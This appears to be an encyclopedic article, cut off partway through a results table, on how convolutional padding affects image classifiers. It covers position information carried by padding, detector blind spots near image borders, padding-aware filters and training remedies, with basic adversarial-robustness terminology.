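# Image borders, padding and the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

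## What a convolutional network does at the edge of an image

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that processes an image by sliding small grids of numbers across it. CNNs were the standard design through the 2010s for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and are still widely used. A classifier's adversarial robustness is how well its answers stay correct when someone alters the picture to cause an error. At the border, the sliding grid extends past the picture, and most networks fill the extra space with made-up values, called padding. This matters for robustness because outputs near the border then depend partly on values that are not from the picture.

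### Convolution and padding

The sliding grid is called a filter, or kernel, and is usually 3×3. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's nine weights by the nine pixel values underneath, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The results form a grid called a feature map. A layer contains many filters, each producing its own feature map, or channel, and the next layer's filters run over the whole stack of maps. The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the map. The receptive field of a value in a feature map is the part of the input image that can affect it. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, the receptive field is a 3×3 patch after one layer and a 5×5 patch after two, and each further layer adds one pixel on every side.

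Without padding, convolution shrinks the map because a filter of width k fits into a row of n pixels in only n − k + 1 positions. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the example of a filter of width 3, which fits into an input of width 4 in two positions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 filters, which reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200 and so remove about 30% of its area. Padding prevents this by adding rows and columns around the map before the convolution. "Same" padding adds (k − 1)/2 pixels on each side and keeps the size constant, "full" padding adds k − 1 and enlarges the map, and "valid" convolution adds nothing.

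Padding also evens out how often the network uses each pixel. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) counts the windows of a 3×3 filter that contain a given pixel. A pixel well inside the image is in nine windows. A corner pixel is in one under valid convolution, four under same padding and nine under full padding.

There are four common ways to choose values for the added cells. The table shows each one applied to the row 1 2 3 4, with two cells added at each end.

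| Padding mode | Added on the left | Row | Added on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 0 | 1 2 3 4 | 0 0 |
| Reflect | 3 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 3 2 |
| Replicate | 1 1 | 1 2 3 4 | 4 4 |
| Circular | 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 |

Reflect padding mirrors the row at each end without repeating the edge pixel. Some software also offers a symmetric mode that does repeat it, so the row 1 2 3 4 gets 2 1 on the left and 4 3 on the right. When the added strip is one pixel wide, symmetric padding is the same as replicate padding.

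Most image classifiers since AlexNet, the 2012 network that made CNNs popular, use zero padding, according to Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) still describes it as the most common strategy. The network in that paper predicts physical simulations, and its designers used zeros at the top, where they expected the simulated quantities to vanish, and copies of the last row at the bottom, where they expected the metal to continue unchanged. Nobody has such knowledge of what lies beyond the edge of a photograph. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) treats every padding mode as an estimate of the missing values, and zero is an exceptionally bad estimate. The image-enlarging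 networks in that study nevertheless learned to reduce their error near the edge to about the same level under every mode. Zero padding left a slightly higher error overall, which fits the idea that the correction uses up some of the network's capacity.

"Padding" has two other meanings in this field. It can mean the bars that preprocessing software adds around a photograph, for example to make an oblong picture square before the network receives it. It can also mean a strip of pixels that an attacker adds around a picture, with values chosen to cause an error. In both cases the added pixels are part of the input, and the network adds its own internal padding around them.

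### A worked example

A 3×3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9. On an image whose pixels are all 1, it outputs 1 away from the border. At an edge, zero padding fills three of the nine cells under the filter, so the output is 6/9. At a corner it fills five, so the output is 4/9. The feature map therefore has a dark rim with darker corners, even though the image is uniform. Replicate, reflect or circular padding would add ones instead of zeros, and the feature map would be uniform too.

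A second averaging layer combines this rim with a new ring of zeros, which widens the affected band to two pixels. After five layers the band is five pixels wide. On a 32×32 map, the size of the images in the widely used CIFAR-10 test set, it then covers 540 of the 1,024 positions, or about 53%, and only the inner 22×22 positions are unaffected by padding. On a 224×224 map the same band covers under 9%, so results from small images may overstate border effects on larger ones. The affected share grows with depth, and after sixteen such layers padding influences every position on the 32×32 map.

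An output that depends on the padding can still depend on it only slightly. Moving inwards from the middle of an edge, the output of the five averaging layers is 0.40, 0.70, 0.89, 0.97 and 0.996, and then exactly 1. The fifth value differs from the interior by less than half a percent. A trained network has different weights, which can reduce or amplify such a difference.

In a real network, the rim grows from layer to layer. Alsallakh and colleagues fed an all-zero image to a traffic-light detector and averaged the feature maps of each layer. The first layer's average map was constant, because padding an all-zero image with zeros changes nothing. The biases made the values non-zero, so from the second layer on, the border differed from the rest of the map. This border was one pixel wide at first and thickened with each layer, until lines began to spread into the map. These lines produced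 blind spots, regions where the detector's response to a traffic light is suppressed.

### How padding gives away position

An operation is translation-equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, and translation-invariant if shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. Convolution on an infinite image is equivariant, so a classifier that averages its last feature maps over all positions should be invariant, classifying a cat the same way anywhere in the frame. This argument fails at the borders of real images for two separate reasons.

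Zero padding lets a convolutional network detect position in an image for two reasons. First, the padding contrasts with the picture. A filter that responds to a step from zero to something brighter will respond along the border of almost any photograph, and later layers can use that response as a landmark. Some trained filters, called padding-aware neurons, respond to little else. Second, with same padding, a filter can't be centred outside the image. If a 3×3 filter's only non-zero weight is at its top left, its output at each position copies the pixel one step up and one step left. A bright dot in the top-left corner of the image therefore appears in the output, but a dot in the bottom-right corner doesn't, because the filter would have to be centred outside the image to copy it. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, demonstrated this with a single 5×5 filter,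 which with zero padding was enough to tell top left from bottom right.

Large networks trained on photographs also carry a good deal of position information. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained one extra 3×3 convolution, without padding, to turn the feature maps into a fixed target picture, such as a ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. The target was the same for every photograph, so it could not be inferred from the photograph's content. They measured the rank correlation between output and target, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no correlation. The convolution scored 0.012 on the raw image, 0.742 on features from VGG16, a 16-layer network, and 0.933 on features from the 152-layer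 ResNet-152.

The read-out scored 0.994 on plain white images with ResNet-152. A white image contains nothing that distinguishes left from right, so the information can only have come from the border. The read-out also did better on deep layers than on shallow ones (0.657 from the fifth stage of VGG16, compared with 0.101 from the first), as expected if the signal starts at the edge and spreads inwards.

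When Islam, Jia and Bruce removed the padding from VGG16 but kept the trained weights, the score fell from 0.742 to 0.381. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights were trained with padding and removing it disturbs the whole network. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), trained a small five-layer network separately for each padding mode and reports scores of 0.406 for zero padding, 0.296 for circular, 0.218 for replicate, 0.212 for reflect and 0.204 for no padding.

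The 2020 paper also trained VGG16 from scratch to label every pixel of a scene, and accuracy (the overlap between predicted and true regions) dropped from 23.1% with zero padding to 12.3% without it. The drop could come from losing position information or from losing resolution, and the 2021 paper suggests that resolution can matter more. On a related task, an unpadded network scored 9.2%, which rose to 61.9% when the researchers enlarged its shrunken maps to the normal size. The score with zero padding was 64.1%.

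Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether a network would rely on position when the task did not require it. Each image showed a red and a green square on black, and the task was to identify which was on the left. In training, the squares were always in the upper half of the image for one answer and in the lower half for the other. The "similar" test kept this pattern and the "dissimilar" test reversed it, so a network would do worse on the second only if it used height. With ordinary zero padding, accuracy was 99.8% on the similar test and 8.4% on the dissimilar one. They also found that ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, could still detect location 128 pixels from the border.

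Full zero padding scored 89.7% on both tests, which seemed to solve the problem. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* that zeros can't be distinguished from a black background, so they repeated the test on a grey background.

| Padding | Similar test, black (Kayhan and van Gemert) | Dissimilar test, black (Kayhan and van Gemert) | Dissimilar test, grey (Lin and colleagues) |
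|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 0.2% | 30.1% |
| Zero, same | 99.8% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| Zero, full | 89.7% | 89.7% | 4.8% |
| Circular, same | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.8% |

The two reasons given above account for most of this pattern. Full padding lets every filter weight reach every pixel, which is enough on black, where the zeros add no contrast. On grey the zeros do add contrast, and accuracy collapses. Circular padding joins the opposite edges, so the image has no border and the network treats every height alike. It also makes "left of" ambiguous, which probably explains the modest 73.7%. The row without padding is harder to explain, because the network received no invented values and still relied on height. The statement in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding" is therefore too strong.

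Lin and colleagues also object to the read-out method. When they repeated it five times per setting, the scores varied more between repeats than between padding modes. The 2021 ranking is therefore doubtful, particularly among replicate, reflect and none, though such variation could hardly explain the gap between 0.012 and 0.933. Their own measure compares the features of a padded crop with those the network would compute if it had the crop's real surroundings, averaged over many images so that the content cancels out. By this measure, every padding mode left a consistent pattern, even one that drew its values at random. The pattern was much stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones, and it formed early in training. They conclude that training produces the pattern and that the choice of padding mode matters less.

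Averaging the final feature maps over all positions does not remove the position information either. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed small pictures in the cells of a black grid and trained a network to identify which cell held the picture from the averaged channels alone. Its accuracy was 100% with zero, reflect or replicate padding. Shuffling the channels cut this to 21.4% on a 7×7 grid with zero padding, because different channels encoded different positions.

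Gavrikov and Keuper reverse the effects of zero and circular padding when they cite earlier work. They write that several works showed zero padding to increase translational invariance and circular padding to break it, citing Islam, Jia and Bruce; Kayhan and van Gemert; and Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*. The first two groups found that ordinary zero padding lets a network use absolute position. The third group reconstructed training images from a network's gradients (the signals that update its weights). They could recover an object's position with a zero-padded network but not with a circular-padded one, which they call "provably translationally invariant".

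Some real findings may have caused the confusion. Full zero padding helped Kayhan and van Gemert on black images, and the theoretical paper *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding* (2023) proves an advantage for padding that enlarges the map. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, networks with zero padding were also far more accurate on small pictures placed anywhere on a large white canvas (79.7% against 24.9% without padding on the largest grid). A network can achieve good accuracy at all positions by using position information. The mistake is in Gavrikov and Keuper's review of earlier work and does not affect their own measurements. Other later papers describe the effect correctly, including Mukai and Yamanaka's *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding* (2023) and *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional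 diffusion models* (2024), which builds the effect into a mathematical account of image generators.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong, usually by a change that would not mislead a person. In the standard formulation the attacker starts from an image x with correct label y and looks for a nearby image x′ that makes the model's loss, its measure of error, as large as possible:

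maximise L(F(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here F is the model, L the loss and ε the budget, whose meaning depends on the distance measure. Under an l-infinity limit, no pixel value may change by more than ε, commonly 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under an l2 limit, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε, so an attacker can change some values more by changing others less. On a 32×32 colour image, an l2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value, or about 6.6/255 if the attacker changes only the outermost ring of pixels. Attacks that add or replace a visible strip usually limit the area of the strip instead of the size of the changes.

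A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to raise the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. A universal attack uses a single perturbation for many images, so the attacker can prepare it before seeing them.

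Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and the figure means little without those two details. The standard way to raise it is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked images with their correct labels. This protects best against attacks like those used in training, so a model trained against faint changes across the whole image may have little protection against a bright strip along the edge.

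## A traffic-light detector with blind spots

Padding can make a detector miss an object that it finds at a slightly different height in the image. In *Mind the Pad*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, Alsallakh and colleagues traced one such failure to padding. A public traffic-light detector found a small but clearly visible light in one frame of a drive and missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was a limited vertical shift as the car moved forward. In both this study and the test of another detector, Mask R-CNN, described below, only the object's position changes, and there is no attacker.

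### How the blind spot forms

The detector is an SSD (single shot multibox detector) that uses a small network, MobileNet-v1, to compute its feature maps. Its training data came from BSTLD, a collection of road scenes with labelled traffic lights. To find small objects, the detector uses the 512 feature maps of its 11th convolutional layer, each a grid of 45×80 positions. At each position, or anchor, it computes a score for every category, including "background", and proposes a box around the object.

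The researchers averaged these feature maps over the BSTLD test set and saw lines that matched nothing in the road scenes. The scenes could not be the source of these lines, because the all-zero image described in the previous section produced similar ones. With that image, the lines began to spread inwards at about the eighth layer.

The researchers then looked at the category scores for the all-zero image. Every anchor correctly favoured "background", but a band of anchors near the top did so more strongly than the rest and had much lower traffic-light scores. A real traffic light in that band is therefore harder to detect. In one road scene, a clearly visible light inside the band scored only 7%, far below the cut-off for a detection. When the researchers shifted the scene up or down to move the light out of the band, its score became high. They also ran the detector on images that each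 contained one traffic light at a different location, and the misses coincided with the band.

Aliasing can cause the same symptom. A layer with a stride of 2 computes only every second output, so a small shift of the image changes which values the network keeps. But aliasing should produce errors that come and go across the whole image, and here they were concentrated in one band. In a more direct test, the researchers switched the detector from zero to symmetric padding, and it could then detect traffic lights in the former blind spots. Its scores still varied slightly and periodically with position, which they attribute to the spacing of the anchors.

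### Why one side receives more padding

The lines differed between the four borders. In the second layer's average map for the all-zero image, for example, values were lower at the left border and higher at the other three. Alsallakh and colleagues relate this asymmetry to how a strided convolution uses its padding.

Take a row of 224 pixels, a 3×3 filter, a stride of 2 and one cell of padding at each end. The padded row has 226 cells. If we number them from 0 to 225, cells 0 and 225 are padding. The number of filter positions, rounding the fraction down, is

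(224 + 2 − 3)/2 + 1 = 111 + 1 = 112

The windows start at cells 0, 2, 4, ..., 222. The first covers cells 0 to 2 and includes the padding on the left. The last covers cells 222 to 224 and ends at the final real pixel. The next window would need cell 226, which does not exist, so the padding on the right goes unused.

A row of 225 pixels has 227 cells after padding, numbered 0 to 226, and room for exactly 113 windows. The last window covers cells 224 to 226, which include the padding on the right. The same applies vertically, so a 224×224 image gets effective padding only at the top and left, while a 225×225 image gets it on all four sides.

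ResNet and MobileNet classifiers have five such downsampling layers. A width of 224 shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so every one of these layers receives an even width and leaves the right-hand padding unused. (ResNet's first layer is a partial exception. It has a 7×7 filter and three cells of padding per side, and its windows reach all three on the left but only two on the right.)

The asymmetry builds up because the outputs drift relative to the image. Counting from zero, output j of a downsampling layer is centred on value 2j of that layer's input, so after five layers output j is centred on pixel 32j. The seven final outputs are therefore centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, but the row ends at pixel 223. The table shows how far the centre of the rightmost output lies from the right edge; the corresponding distance on the left is always zero.

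| Downsampling layer | Output width, 224-pixel input | Distance from right edge | Output width, 225-pixel input | Distance from right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 1 pixel | 113 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 3 pixels | 57 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | 7 pixels | 29 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 pixels | 15 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 31 pixels | 8 | 0 |

The network still receives the right edge of the picture, because receptive fields extend well beyond their centres. But pixels at the right and bottom have fewer paths to the output.

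Uneven padding also affects what the network learns. During training, the left column and top row of a strided 3×3 filter are regularly applied to zeros from the padding, while the right column and bottom row never are. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged all the filters in each layer of three ResNets trained on 224×224 images. A few of the mean filters next to downsampling layers were clearly lopsided. Retraining on 225×225 images made them much more symmetric.

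Their general condition for even padding is that the windows exactly span the padded input. For a downsampling layer i with input height h(i−1), output height h(i), stride s, filter size k and padding p, this means

h(i−1) = s · (h(i) − 1) + k − 2p

In ResNet and MobileNet, s is 2 and k − 2p is 1, so the condition becomes h(i−1) = 2h(i) − 1. Applying it five times gives

h(0) = 32 · (h(5) − 1) + 1

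The height and width of the image must therefore be one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257. The usual size of 224 does not meet this condition. It does suit VGG-16, which needs a multiple of 32 because it downsamples by taking the largest value in each 2×2 block, without padding. With an unsuitable size, VGG networks discard the last row and column instead. A 127×127 image loses a row and a column at each of the five downsampling layers.

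*The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) describes a related problem in networks designed to respond consistently to rotated images. On CIFAR-10, whose images have an even width, 3×3 filters with a stride above 1 made the networks only approximately consistent. The solution was to use a stride of 1 and downsample with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block.

### The remedies and their effect on accuracy

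The simplest remedy is to change the input size. Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged the ImageNet images to 225×225 by adding one line of constant pixels on a randomly chosen side, which adds no information about the picture. They retrained five classifiers and measured how often the top answer was correct.

| Network | 224×224 | 225×225 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
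| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

To check that the larger size was not the cause, they retrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 226×226 images and saw no further improvement. This control is limited because, by the arithmetic above, a width of 226 shrinks to 113 and then follows the same sequence as 225, so its padding is uneven only in the first layer. Both sizes also give a final feature map of 8×8 instead of 7×7, so the control cannot separate the benefit of even padding from any benefit of the larger map.

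Other padding modes avoid this difficulty because the image can stay at 224×224. Circular padding raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.93% to 70.28%, about the same gain as from the new size. Partial convolution, which treats the padded cells as missing and rescales the sum of the remaining ones, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to 76.61%. Both changes also made the mean filters more symmetric.

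These gains are small, and the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies between repeated training runs. It also lists two accuracies for ResNet-50 with zero padding at 224×224, 75.65% and 76.15%, which differ by more than either remedy gained on that network. The better evidence is that accuracy rose in all five networks.

The traffic-light detector improved more. The researchers retrained it with symmetric padding and measured average precision, which combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

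| Minimum overlap | Zero padding | Symmetric padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

The gain of about 7 points at an overlap of 0.50 suggests that padding matters more for finding small objects than for classifying whole photographs. Even with symmetric padding, the right and bottom borders remained difficult at this detector's input size. Zero padding, however, can make training and inference as much as 50% faster than other modes, according to Alsallakh and colleagues.

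A follow-up, *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues, 2025), extends these results to segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel. It compares a segmentation network built on ResNet-50 before and after retraining with partial convolution. Retraining raised the share of pixels that kept their labels from 95.42% to 98.06% when the image was shifted, and from 91.42% to 93.61% when it was mirrored. Accuracy barely changed (60.5% against 60.7%). Both versions were trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images, so this common form of training had not removed the problem.

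The follow-up also found that uneven padding is not the only cause of lopsided filters, since the task itself can favour one direction. A VGG-16 network trained to count heads had lopsided filters, although VGG downsamples without padding.

### Foveation: fewer routes from the edge

Even when padding is equal on all sides, pixels near the edge have less influence on the output. Alsallakh and colleagues call this foveation, after the fovea, the central part of the retina where vision is sharpest. They measure it by counting the paths from each input pixel to the final feature map. *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects*, by Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues, presents the same counts as an interactive visualisation.

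In a single zero-padded 3×3 layer, nine windows include a central pixel but only four include a corner pixel. This difference compounds with depth. After five such layers with a stride of 1, a central pixel has 243 × 243 = 59,049 paths to the output, a pixel in the middle of an edge has 96 × 243 = 23,328 (about 40% as many), and a corner pixel has 96 × 96 = 9,216 (about 16%).

The padding mode changes this pattern:

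- Without padding, the loss of influence extends far into the image, which may help explain the poor accuracy of unpadded networks.
- Circular and symmetric padding give every pixel the same number of paths.
- Reflect padding favours a line just inside the border over the border itself.
- Replicate padding favours the border when the added strip is wider than one pixel, because it copies the outermost pixel several times.

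The affected band also widens with depth. ResNet-101 has twice as many layers with filters larger than 1×1 as ResNet-50, and its band is twice as wide. Uneven padding makes the pattern asymmetric. For ResNet-50, the path counts are symmetric on a 257×257 image but lower at the bottom and right on a 256×256 one.

Path counts reflect a network's structure but not its trained weights, which can make some paths far more important than others. They show where a network is likely to be weak, but measuring the weakness requires a test with real objects. Foveation reduces the influence of pixels towards the edge, whereas the traffic-light detector's blind spot came from padding artefacts that spread inwards and suppressed the traffic-light score.

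### Moving objects towards the border in Mask R-CNN

*An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks* (Wloka and Tsotsos, 2020) ran such a test on Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that detects and outlines objects. The paper used the standard pretrained version from the software library torchvision, unmodified.

They cut 284 objects, such as cats, cars and handbags, out of photographs in COCO, a large dataset for object detection. They pasted the objects into 34 high-resolution backgrounds at plausible places, putting an aeroplane in the sky, for example. They made 3,980 combinations of object and background, each with the object at four sizes, for a total of 15,920 test images.

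Wloka and Tsotsos changed an object's position in the frame by moving an 800×800 crop window over the larger image. The object stayed where it was in the scene, so its immediate surroundings changed only where the crop cut them off. The object was always fully visible. For the smallest objects, the distance from the border ranged from 0 to 350 pixels, with more test positions near the border. They recorded how often any prediction overlapped the object (the detection rate) and how often a correctly labelled one did.

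| Longest side of object | Drop in detection rate near the border |
|---|---|
| 40 pixels | About 10–15 points, still measurable 75 pixels from the border |
| 64 pixels | 7–10 points at the very edge, about 3 points across the 75-pixel band |
| 96 pixels | 2–3 points along the edge, about 6 in the corners |
| 144 pixels | Under 2 points, even in the corners |

Near the border, correctly labelled detections of the smallest objects dropped by 5–10 points. A 75-pixel band along the border covers about 34% of an 800×800 image, so the weakness affects a substantial area. Large objects are affected less because much of each one lies away from the border, where the feature maps are more reliable. The network's confidence also fell near the border, but the accuracy of its outlines showed no consistent pattern. For the smallest objects, the outlines were slightly more accurate near the border, perhaps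 because the network detected only the easiest objects there.

Wloka and Tsotsos attribute the drop to padding, but their experiment does not isolate padding as the cause. They tested one network with one padding mode, and they note that comparing modes would require retraining the network with each. Another possible cause, visible in their map of COCO, is that the network saw few objects near the border during training, because photographers usually place objects near the centre. The traffic-light study has stronger evidence because its blind spots disappeared when the padding was changed.

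Later work gives reason to doubt that position explains much of the general weakness of detectors near borders. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured average precision separately in each zone of the image, using ten detectors and five datasets. Poorer results near the border were common. One detector, GFocal, scored 15.4 points lower in the outer zone than in the inner one on a standard test set. Yet moving objects to the centre did not reliably improve detection. Zheng and colleagues conclude that detectors do worse near the border mainly because objects there in the data follow subtly different visual patterns from those in the centre.

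This finding does not necessarily contradict the Mask R-CNN result. In one test, Zheng and colleagues placed objects on a 600×600 black image and compared nine zones, each about 200 pixels wide. Averaging over such wide zones could hide a drop that mainly affects small objects within 75 pixels of the border. Differences in the data may well explain most of the gap on ordinary photographs, but they cannot explain why Mask R-CNN missed the same object in the same scene more often when the crop placed it near the border.

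## Filters that detect padding, and training methods meant to weaken them

A network can use the border as a landmark only if some of its filters detect the padding. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) developed a test for such filters and found some in all three pretrained classifiers they examined. Other groups have proposed training methods that make the border a less reliable landmark or replace the zeros in the padding with something less conspicuous. None of the papers introducing these methods tests them against an attack, so their results provide evidence about bias and accuracy but not about security.

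### Testing a filter for its response to padding

Ordinary edge detectors also respond to padding. A 3×3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right outputs 0 on a uniform area of ones. At the left border, zeros from the padding replace the left column of ones, and the output is 3. A step from dark to bright inside the picture can produce the same output, so this filter does not distinguish the border from an edge in the picture. A padding-aware filter's response to padding stands out even from its responses to edges in the picture.

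Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues look for this difference in a filter's outputs, because its weights are hard to interpret. They run a batch of photographs through the network and sort each filter's outputs into five groups: the top row, the bottom row, the left column, the right column and the centre. They compare the groups using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

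The test has two steps:

1. Compare the outputs at one border with all the outputs in the centre. Most of the centre contains no edge, so a high value suggests an edge detector of some kind.
2. Compare the same border outputs with only the highest or lowest outputs in the centre, taking as many as there are positions along the border. These extremes stand in for the filter's responses to real edges.

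A filter counts as padding-aware if it scores above 0.5 in both steps. One ResNet-50 filter scored 0.53 at the top border in the first step and 0.0 in the second, so it is an edge detector but not padding-aware.

The second step assumes that the picture contains at least as many edge positions as one border. This is reasonable for large feature maps but doubtful for small ones in deep layers. On a 7×7 map, the test compares seven border outputs with the seven most extreme of only 25 central outputs, and those seven may not be extreme, so the counts for the deepest layers could be too high.

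### How many there are and where they sit

The researchers tested every filter of 3×3 or larger in three networks trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters tested | Layer with the highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% | 6th (7%) |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% | 2nd (31%) |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% | 8th (16%) |

They estimate from these counts that padding-aware filters make up at least 1.5–3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the ResNet-50 count from 81 to 193. The test also misses filters that receive the border signal from an earlier layer. For example, one ResNet-50 filter responds along the second row of the map, where a 3×3 window contains no padding. Its response disappears when the network uses reflect padding, so it must depend on padding indirectly.

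None of the three networks had padding-aware filters in the first layer, possibly because standard preprocessing subtracts the average colour from the image, which makes a zero equivalent to a mid-tone that contrasts less with the picture. In ResNet-50, 60 of the 81 padding-aware filters are in the four layers directly after the network halves the size of its feature maps. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the explicit border signal fades as it mixes with other information, and that the network detects the padding again at intervals.

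About three-quarters of the padding-aware filters respond to a single border, most often the bottom one. Uneven padding cannot explain why the bottom border is the most common, because on 224×224 images it affects the top and left more. The breakdown by border has an error for MobileNetV3, whose categories add up to 193 filters instead of 138.

### What happens when the signal is removed

To measure the influence of these filters, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched the 81 in ResNet-50 from zero padding to reflect padding, without retraining or otherwise changing the network. In the examples they inspected, this made a filter's border outputs indistinguishable from its central ones. As a control, they switched 81 other filters, chosen at random from the same layers in the same proportions.

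They added up the probability that each network assigned to a class over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then divided the altered network's total by the original's. Twelve classes gained 7% or more. Eleven were animals, led by the cheetah at 10%, and the other was "sliding door". Twenty-five classes lost a similar amount, including drums, tents and stethoscopes, and none of these was an animal. In the original network, the padding signal therefore seems to slightly raise the probabilities of some objects and lower those of many animals. In the control, most classes did not change.

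These shifts rarely changed the predicted label. Among the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most, only 67 received a different label. The network gave each of the 30 most affected images the same wrong label before and after the change. The paper does not give the altered network's overall accuracy.

The researchers selected the padding-aware filters because their outputs at the border are unusual, so changing the padding was bound to alter those outputs more than the outputs of the randomly chosen filters in the control. The comparison shows that later layers pass this larger change on to the network's output, but it does not show that the network needs the information.

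### Position cue or shortcut

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues consider padding-aware filters useful for some tasks and harmful for others. They can help where the framing is fixed, as in retinal photographs or footage from a stationary security camera, because a feature's distance from the border then has a stable meaning. Using trained filters to detect a constant is still wasteful. The researchers suggest writing coordinates into the padding instead, so that each padded cell would also encode its row or column.

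Studies of other tasks support this view. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) argued that a convolution can infer its position from padding. It trained networks to draw a square in the centre of the output from inputs unrelated to the square, and they succeeded. *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) tested networks that predict how objects move. When the input image was constant and the filters had biases, only zero padding gave good predictions. When the input was a fixed random pattern, which can itself mark positions, all four padding modes did about equally well.

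*Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone planner that used a transformation to account for the different meaning of each image region. Removing the transformation made little difference, which the paper attributes to the position information that zero padding already provides.

Position is a less reliable cue in photographs of objects that can appear anywhere. A network that learns where objects usually appear in its training images may do worse on images with different framing. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) treats zero padding as a shortcut of this kind, because the padding changes the features of pixels near the boundary of a skin image.

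For ImageNet, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Photographers may frame animals more carefully than objects, so that distance from the border carries information about the class. Alternatively, the network may use the border as a reference point for memorising difficult training images. They recommend reflect padding as the default unless the task needs the position information.

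### Feature-map random padding

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Random Padding Data Augmentation*, try to make the border a less reliable landmark by varying the amount of padding on each side during training. For padding of thickness n, their method works as follows:

1. Start with no padding on any side.
2. Choose one of four corners at random: top left, top right, bottom left or bottom right.
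3. Add one line of zeros to each of the two sides that meet at that corner.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been 2n draws, then apply the convolution.

The padded map always has the normal size, but its content may be off-centre. With n = 1, there are two draws, so the left side receives zero, one or two columns with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the right side receives the rest. Rows are divided between the top and bottom in the same way. The padding is equal on all four sides a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the content shifts by one pixel horizontally, vertically or both. The method has no weights to train, and its designers recommend it for the first two padded layers.

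They checked for position information with the read-out method of Islam, Jia and Bruce. With a natural photograph and a target that brightened from one side to the other, the rank correlation was 0.411 for an ordinary VGG16 and −0.116 for one trained with random padding. With a plain white image, the correlations were 0.243 and 0.023.

These scores may be unreliable. Eleven of VGG16's 13 convolutional layers still used ordinary zero padding, which should have given them a new border signal. For a target with a bright centre, the correlation on the natural photograph was −0.49, although a trained read-out that finds no position information should score near zero. The ordinary VGG16 also scored far below the 0.742 that Islam, Jia and Bruce reported. Lin and colleagues had already found that results from this kind of read-out vary widely between repeats.

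With random padding, accuracy improved for all four networks on all three datasets. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Fashion-MNIST contains small grey images of clothing. The table gives test error, so lower is better. The networks used random padding in their first two padded layers, except ResNet-18, which used it only in the first.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
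|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.19% → 12.93% | 44.57% → 41.54% | 12.74% → 9.59% |
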